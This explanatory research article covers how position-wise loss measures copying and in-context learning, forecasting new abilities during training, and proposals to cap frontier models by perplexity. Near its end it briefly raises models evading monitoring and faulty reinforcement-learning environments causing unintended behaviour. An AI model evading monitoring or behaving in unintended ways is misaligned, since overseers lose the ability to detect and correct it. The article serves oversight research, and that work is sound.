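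Approximate copying may support few-shot learning, or the model may have had less to learn from, because the rule also discards many tokens unrelated to copying. Şahin and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat the variant as a stress test. A model with 52.5% of tokens left out at random would help distinguish the two explanations, but they ran that control only at 31.7%. So far, the results are much stronger evidence against the need for exact copying than against the need for approximate copying.

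### Leaving copyable tokens out of the score

G can measure almost nothing but copying even when most tokens can't be copied. In the invented example below, copyable tokens (those that complete a repeated pair) make up 10% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500. All losses are in nats.

| Checkpoint | Copyable tokens, either position | Other tokens at 50 | Other tokens at 500 | G, all tokens | G, other tokens only |
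|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Between A and B, the model learns only to copy. Its average loss at position 50 falls only from 3.59 to 3.49, because few tokens there are copyable, but at position 500 it falls from 3.50 to 3.10, so G more than quadruples. Between B and C, the gain from context on tokens that the model can't copy doubles, but G rises by only 0.03, which would be easy to miss.

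As a remedy, Şahin and colleagues calculated G only on documents where copying can predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these documents, the ordinary model's G rose gradually instead of jumping suddenly. HAPAX's G also rose, and the two models' curves were statistically indistinguishable. When Şahin and colleagues also excluded near-copies, G rose for Thresholded-HAPAX too.

This copy-filtered difference is clearly better for measuring more than copying, but it is biased against models that copy, because the filter depends on which token actually came next. After an earlier "Mrs Dursley", it keeps "Mrs Potter", where an induction head makes the prediction worse, and drops a second "Mrs Dursley", where the head helps. This bias may partly explain why HAPAX had lower losses than the ordinary model on the tokens the filter keeps.

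The filter also changes the late tokens more than the early ones. A token pair that is still new after 499 tokens may be unusually hard to predict, so the filtered G can be small, or even negative, in a model that uses context well. Rolled text doesn't fix this, because the filter makes the tokens at the two positions different again. Changes in the filtered G between checkpoints are easier to interpret than its level, because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same tokens.

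The filtered difference is not a few-shot test either. It rises gradually during training, as few-shot accuracy does, but so do many other measures of an improving model. To show that one predicts the other, someone would have to compare the two across many models.

### Copying and combining

Few-shot learning may itself be several abilities. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which copying from the examples and applying their rules give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words and shows three of the four possible combinations:

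- "Big" adds *-or*, "small" adds *-il*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*.
- A small one is *gib-il-um*, small many are *vok-il-nak* and a big one is *zud-or-um*.
- The question is how to write "big many" for the new word *wug*.

Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example, the big one, gives *wug-or-um*. In most few-shot tests, the two methods would give the same answer.

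Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 did not.

The researchers also blocked the models' attention to particular words when they answered. Blocking a Pythia model's attention to the closest example's last ending shifted its preference towards the correct answer, while blocking a larger Qwen3 model's attention to the word "many" in the question shifted its preference towards the copied one. They then ran the test on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to see when each part of the skill appeared.

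| OLMo-2-7B can | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeat the new word reliably | 11 billion |
| Apply the definitions one at a time | 76 billion for the first kind of ending, 338 billion for the second |
| Respond more to the question than to the closest example | 336–630 billion |
| Pick the correct form out of four more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Write the correct form on at least 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

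Yang and colleagues didn't measure G, but in other models G jumps within the first few billion training tokens. If OLMo-2-7B is similar, its G levelled off long before most of these changes, and G would be a poor guide to when the model learned to combine definitions.

However, when each ability appears depends on the test. When the researchers replaced the made-up words with short codes, the same model passed the threshold for picking the correct answer at 143 billion tokens and the threshold for writing it at 131 billion. The order also varied somewhat between training runs, and 11 of the 16 public series of checkpoints they examined never got above chance. The results are good evidence that the abilities can develop separately, but the token counts are specific to one model and one task.

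Loss in general can also fail to reflect a new skill. Yang and colleagues continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model that tended to copy, with synthetic documents making up 3% of the new text. These documents defined endings and then included questions about them. By the end of training, the model wrote the correct form almost every time, but its average loss on general text had changed by less than 0.001 nats. G measured on such text would probably not have reflected the new skill either, unless losses at different positions had changed in opposite directions.

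The skill was also narrow. Similar training brought five larger models close to a perfect score on the made-up words, but gave them no clear overall gain on other tests of combining rules. Exercises built from real documents made models better at classifying text when the prompt gave the categories made-up names, by more than 17 points on two datasets, but didn't change performance on the made-up words. If different kinds of few-shot learning can improve separately, no single number is likely to track them all.

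### What Olsson and colleagues meant to measure

Olsson and colleagues chose their score to measure context use in general and did not offer it as a test of few-shot learning. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* calls their definition "task-agnostic" and notes that few-shot learning can also involve interactions between the examples.

Their remark that the broad view correlates with few-shot tasks on average was about general loss. G is meant to cancel out the effect of general competence, so there was little reason to expect it to show the same correlation.

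HAPAX strengthens the main claim made by Olsson and colleagues. In 2022 they could show by direct intervention that induction heads drive the score, but only in small models. When Şahin and colleagues trained much larger models without the incentive to copy, the jump in G disappeared. This supports the idea that copying causes the jump, even if part of the effect comes from how HAPAX's training worked.

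The 2022 paper gave readers reason to treat the score as a measure of few-shot learning. It called the repetition of arbitrary sequences "a (simple) form of few-shot learning" and argued that the attention heads that do this also perform more abstract tasks.

G is still useful for its original purpose. Tasks like keeping track of a character's name or reusing a variable in a program are a large part of how models use context, and few-shot tests mostly don't measure them.

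### What to report with G

- **The losses at positions 50 and 500.**
- **The copy-filtered difference.** Include the share of tokens removed at each position, since a filter that removes half the late tokens leaves a very different test.
- **Accuracy on repeated random tokens.** This shows when the model learned to copy.
- **Few-shot accuracy with no examples and with several.** The gain from adding examples is closer to learning from them than the final accuracy is, though examples can also help just by showing the answer format.
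- **Separate results for tasks with the answer in the prompt and tasks without it.** HAPAX was much worse at most tasks of the first kind and about as good as the ordinary model at the second, so a combined average would have hidden the result.
- **A test with made-up or exchanged labels.** If the prompt says that "blicket" means sports news, the model has to get the meaning from the prompt. Use several labels and let the correct one appear among the examples, so that a habit of avoiding repetition doesn't look like learning.

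## Using the curves to warn of new abilities during training

Researchers found most of the changes described so far by examining checkpoints after a training run had finished. A developer who fears that a model will learn to write working cyberattacks needs to know during the run, in time to pause it or add safeguards.

### What counts as a warning

A useful warning comes before the ability appears, is about an ability that someone named in advance, and has a known rate of false alarms. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, complains that earlier studies of warning signals never scored them as forecasts in this way.

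Scoring a warning requires a fixed criterion for when a model has the ability. Howe first counted an ability as present once it reached half its highest value in the run, but this rule failed on one public model because of an outlier late in training. A live monitor couldn't use the rule anyway, because the highest value is unknown until the run ends.

The lead is the number of training steps between the alarm and the ability's appearance. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the alarm goes off, counting only runs in which the ability never appears. A run that stopped too early is a poor test of this rate, because the ability might have appeared with more training.

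Monitoring many abilities at once makes false alarms likely. Suppose a lab has independent alarms for 50 abilities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per run. If the model acquires none of the abilities, there is still a 92% chance that at least one alarm goes off. A lab that paused an expensive run each time its alarms went off would probably soon start ignoring them.

### The case for loss curves

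Loss curves are continuous and need no task, so they are well suited to detecting abilities that nobody thought to test for. Barez and colleagues argue that splitting the loss can also expose changes, such as the phase change, that appear only as a small bump in the average.

All-or-nothing scoring can hide a jump in ability as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model has the same chance of getting each token right, and only a perfect answer earns credit.

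| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

Between the first two rows the loss falls by 1.6 nats, but a 100-question test would probably give a score of zero both times. The benchmark would not show this improvement even if it happened in one sudden step. Between the last two rows the loss falls by only 0.17 nats, while the score rises by 49 points.

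The sudden jump in ability may still matter most. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a model that gets 95% of tokens right is far more dangerous than one that gets 80% right. It makes sense to define the ability by the finished result and base the alarm on a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer.

A more basic problem with the token-loss difference, G, is that it jumped only once in Olsson and colleagues' models, very early in training. A general alarm based on G would therefore go off early in nearly every run and then give no further warning, whatever the model learned next.

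### Forecasting when copying begins

Howe's forecasts are about copying by induction heads. An induction head can't work without an earlier head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used this previous-token head as the warning sign.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. The distances varied because a model could otherwise have learned to look back a set number of tokens instead of searching for a match.

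Howe measured copying by how much better a model predicted repeated text than new text, and counted the ability as present when this advantage reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. That happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the previous-token score, which measures how strongly an attention head attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the start of copying | Median lead |
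|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, gradual rise in copying | −0.03 | – |

Ranking the runs by either of the first two signals gives almost the same order as ranking them by when copying started. But although Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, to give that signal the best possible chance, the loss usually crossed it only 50 steps before copying met the criterion, and in the worst case 25 steps after. The loss therefore mostly detected a change already under way. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake because rank correlation ignores how far in advance a signal appears.

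The models also improved slightly at copying before the main jump. Howe couldn't use the timing of this early improvement to predict when the jump would come, so watching the models' behaviour more closely wouldn't have improved the forecast.

Howe used the first 15 runs to forecast that copying would begin 975 steps after the alarm, give or take 150. The forecast was right for all 15 remaining runs. Batch size and context length largely set the timing of the phase change, but they were the same in every run, so a forecast based only on them would have had to cover the whole range of 1,750 steps.

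#### Runs in which copying couldn't form

Howe also trained 15 models that had no way to learn copying, and the alarm didn't go off in any of them. Ten trained on the same language without repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, so they couldn't form induction heads.

This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form in the first ten anyway. It didn't, because without repetition a model needed only the current token to predict the next one.

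Howe then designed a language to make the alarm fail. In this language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even when nothing repeated. In ten runs where copying couldn't form, the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Before these runs, Howe had specified a fix, which was to sound the alarm only when the previous-token head and the early rise in copying appeared at the same evaluation. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in either language. In ten runs of the second language in which copying formed, the alarms came in exactly the order that copying started, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early rise was useless for timing in the first language, but it helped to rule out false alarms here.

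English is more like the second language than the first. The word after "of" is easier to guess if the word before "of" was "king", so training on English favors previous-token heads whether or not the model ever learns to copy. Anyone using the simple alarm on ordinary text would need to test it on models that can't learn copying. HAPAX, which Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, is close to such a model, although it still copied a little.

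Howe describes the false-alarm rate as certified because the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. "Certified" is a strong word for that evidence, since a true rate of almost 9% would still produce no false alarms in about one in twenty sets of 33 runs.

#### Forecasts under new training settings

Howe recorded the original forecast in a public repository before testing it on models it had never covered. It was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language of the first kind. None of the six blocked runs triggered the alarm.

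The gap between the alarm and the start of copying did not stay fixed at 975 steps when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. When Howe looked back over 80 runs, the alarm had typically come 84% of the way to the start of copying, whatever the settings. After an alarm at step 5,500, copying should therefore begin at around step 6,545.

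This proportional rule held in all five new test runs at another learning rate, but its margin of error was much wider. Howe allowed copying to begin at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 5,500 would predict a start between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That 1,375-step range is not much narrower than the full range of start times in the original 30 runs. The rule works under more settings, but a developer who already knows when copying usually begins would learn much less from it.

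#### Public models and the limits of the result

The previous-token head also formed before copying in public models. In the Pythia models, it was present by about 1.07 billion training tokens, when copying was still close to zero, and copying was strong at the next checkpoint Howe examined. In OLMo, the head was present at 8 billion tokens and copying passed the 2-nat criterion at 12 billion. Aoyama and colleagues, however, thought OLMo's transition was probably over by its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens. The two studies disagree perhaps because they define the transition differently.

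Public models can't show whether the head predicts the timing of individual runs. All five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined share the same batch and context sizes, and copying appeared at the same point in each.

Howe tested one ability in small models and did not test G. Because G rises as induction heads form, it would probably behave much like the loss threshold, accurately showing when copying appears but giving little advance warning. Someone could check this with little extra work by measuring loss by position in the same 30 runs.

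The method is harder to apply to more worrying abilities. Researchers know what comes before an induction head, but they haven't identified a precursor for most abilities of concern. Howe also points out that a frontier lab trains its largest model only once and has no blocked version for comparison.

### Other ways to monitor a run

An alarm can stop working when the training recipe changes. Howe studied this in 466 runs of grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. One alarm, based on the overall size of the network's weights, worked in ordinary runs, but its median warning time fell to zero when Howe changed the training, including by holding that size fixed. A more complex alarm, tuned to avoid false alarms, also failed because it used the same information.

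Another of Howe's signals needed no labelled examples of the ability, so it is the closest of these signals to a loss curve. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test planned in advance, it gave false alarms on new runs, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training. A monitor that needs no task can easily respond to something unrelated to the ability.

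The loss can also be split by example. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced POLCA, which breaks each example's change in loss into parts that correspond to different directions in which the weights move, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. If additions that require carrying a digit all became easier at the same time, they could form a group even if the average loss stayed smooth. This can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test, but only after the losses have changed, so POLCA is better suited to finding out what a model has just learned than to forecasting what it will learn next.

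Measures of a model's internal circuits can jump even when its accuracy rises smoothly. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Beyond Induction Heads*, where they trained small transformers to work out a task from examples instead of copying an answer, and different circuits formed one after another. Monitoring accuracy alone would miss those changes, but monitoring the circuits requires knowing which ones to measure, and in a large model researchers may not have identified them.

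The most direct approach is to test the ability itself. ASAP (October 2026) runs agentic tests, which involve many steps and tool use, on unfinished models. A success is strong evidence of the ability, but a failure is ambiguous because a half-trained base model may have the skill and still not follow the instructions. A short round of instruction tuning on a copy of the checkpoint should make failures easier to interpret. Detecting rare successes also takes many attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row.

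### Perplexity as a limit on frontier models

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss to decide how far the most capable models should be allowed to advance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for perplexity as a shared measure that could inform safety standards. Labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

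Eight days later, on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where to set that limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

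Pachocki also published the log-perplexity (average loss) of 13 OpenAI base models on held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The graph plots one average per model against release date, not loss by context position or training step, so it can't show when any one model learned something.

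The curve was nearly flat until 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period to what happened after pretraining. It also warns that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the comparison.

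#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 paper that plotted loss by context position. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit.

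The first problem is that it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. The scores come from a composite measure of capability, and the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

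| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit that tightened as loss fell would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a lab could make its loss worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but might find it much harder to judge whether a new tokenizer or training objective was a trick or a real improvement.

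The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and says that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

#### How much a limit would miss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate the size of the first problem. He fitted their capability scores to the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. For models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

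If the same held for the leading labs, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if a cap made labs put more effort into post-training, in which case progress might slow by less than half. The estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code, so the choice of test text is probably not the main problem with the proposal.

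Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, because slower progress in pretraining gives people more time even if progress elsewhere continues. But they think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so capabilities could rise very quickly if the limit were lifted or a lab broke it.

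### Why reinforcement learning hardly shows in the loss

Pretraining loss measures the base model before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't capture the effects of that stage. Two finished models built on the same base model share its pretraining loss surface, including G, even if one can do a day's work as a programmer and the other can only chat.

Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't help much. Suppose the training teaches a model to write "Wait" after a draft answer and then check it. The probability of "Wait" at that point rises from 0.05 to 0.8, so the loss on that token falls by 2.8 nats wherever "Wait" comes next in the test text. If this happens once in every 10,000 tokens, the average loss falls by less than 0.0003 nats.

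The average loss could even rise during reinforcement learning, which rewards text that gets results. Such text may look quite different from the text people publish. For example, most people don't write "Wait" after a calculation, so a model that has learned to give the word a high probability there will predict ordinary text worse. A rise in loss could therefore accompany a new skill, a lost skill or just a change of style.

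To follow this stage, a lab needs to save checkpoints during reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and test them on tasks. The labs hold those checkpoints for the most capable models, so outsiders can measure a full loss surface only for models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints.

An outside group could choose the test documents and ask a lab to report the loss at each position for every checkpoint, without the lab releasing its weights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for measuring perplexity. They add that auditors should be able to read the training code and data, and perhaps train a model further to bring out abilities the lab has hidden.

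### A monitoring procedure

Before the main run, the developer should write down the abilities it is concerned about and a fixed criterion for each, such as solving 10% of a private set of hacking exercises within 20 attempts. It should then do small trial runs with the same training recipe. Several of these should differ only in their random seed, to show how much the curves vary by chance.

Other trial runs should be negative controls that can't learn the ability, for example because the developer removed the text that teaches it. Some of these should still encourage the suspected precursor to develop, as Howe's second language did. Howe requires at least five negative controls, but that is very few for estimating a false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms, it takes 59 independent runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

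During the main run, the developer should save checkpoints often and log the following measurements on the same material each time.

| What to log | What should trigger a closer look |
|---|---|
| Loss at every context position, with early and late averages kept separate | The gap between early and late loss changes by more than it did between neighbouring checkpoints in the trial runs |
| Loss on code, mathematics, prose and several languages | One kind of text departs from its trend and the others don't |
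| Loss on repeated token pairs, and the copy-filtered difference | Either one bends while the overall average stays smooth |
| Loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of documents | Many related tokens become easier at the same checkpoint |
| Copying of random sequences, and tasks with made-up labels | Accuracy starts to rise, or falls after a long stable period |
| Probability of the right answer on tests of each named ability | It rises at several checkpoints in a row, even if the benchmark score is still zero |
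| Known precursor circuits, with an early sign of the behaviour itself | Both pass their thresholds at the same checkpoint |

Developers should also log the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and data mixture, because a change in any of them can change the shape of every curve at once. When a change in the curves calls for a closer look, they should check those settings first, then repeat the measurement on new documents and at the next checkpoint. If the change is still there, they can read the tokens whose loss moved most for clues about what the model has learned. They can then write a few tasks that depend on the same skill and try them on lightly instruction-tuned copies of the checkpoints from before and after the change.

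A bend in the loss alone shouldn't stop a run, since most bends will have harmless causes. A reasonable rule is to pause if the model meets the criterion for a named ability, or if a combined alarm with a measured false-alarm rate goes off. If the alarm goes off, the developer can use the lead time to test the ability directly and prepare safeguards.

Once reinforcement learning begins, task tests should replace the loss curves as the main source of warnings. Kaplan suggests tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The first two can also be tested on checkpoints during reinforcement learning, with enough attempts per task to detect a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1%.

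Alarms from the trial runs apply only to the training recipe that produced them. If the developer halves the learning rate midway through the main run, a forecast that an ability will appear in 975 steps could be wrong by more than a thousand steps, and the developer needs to repeat the trial runs with the new schedule.
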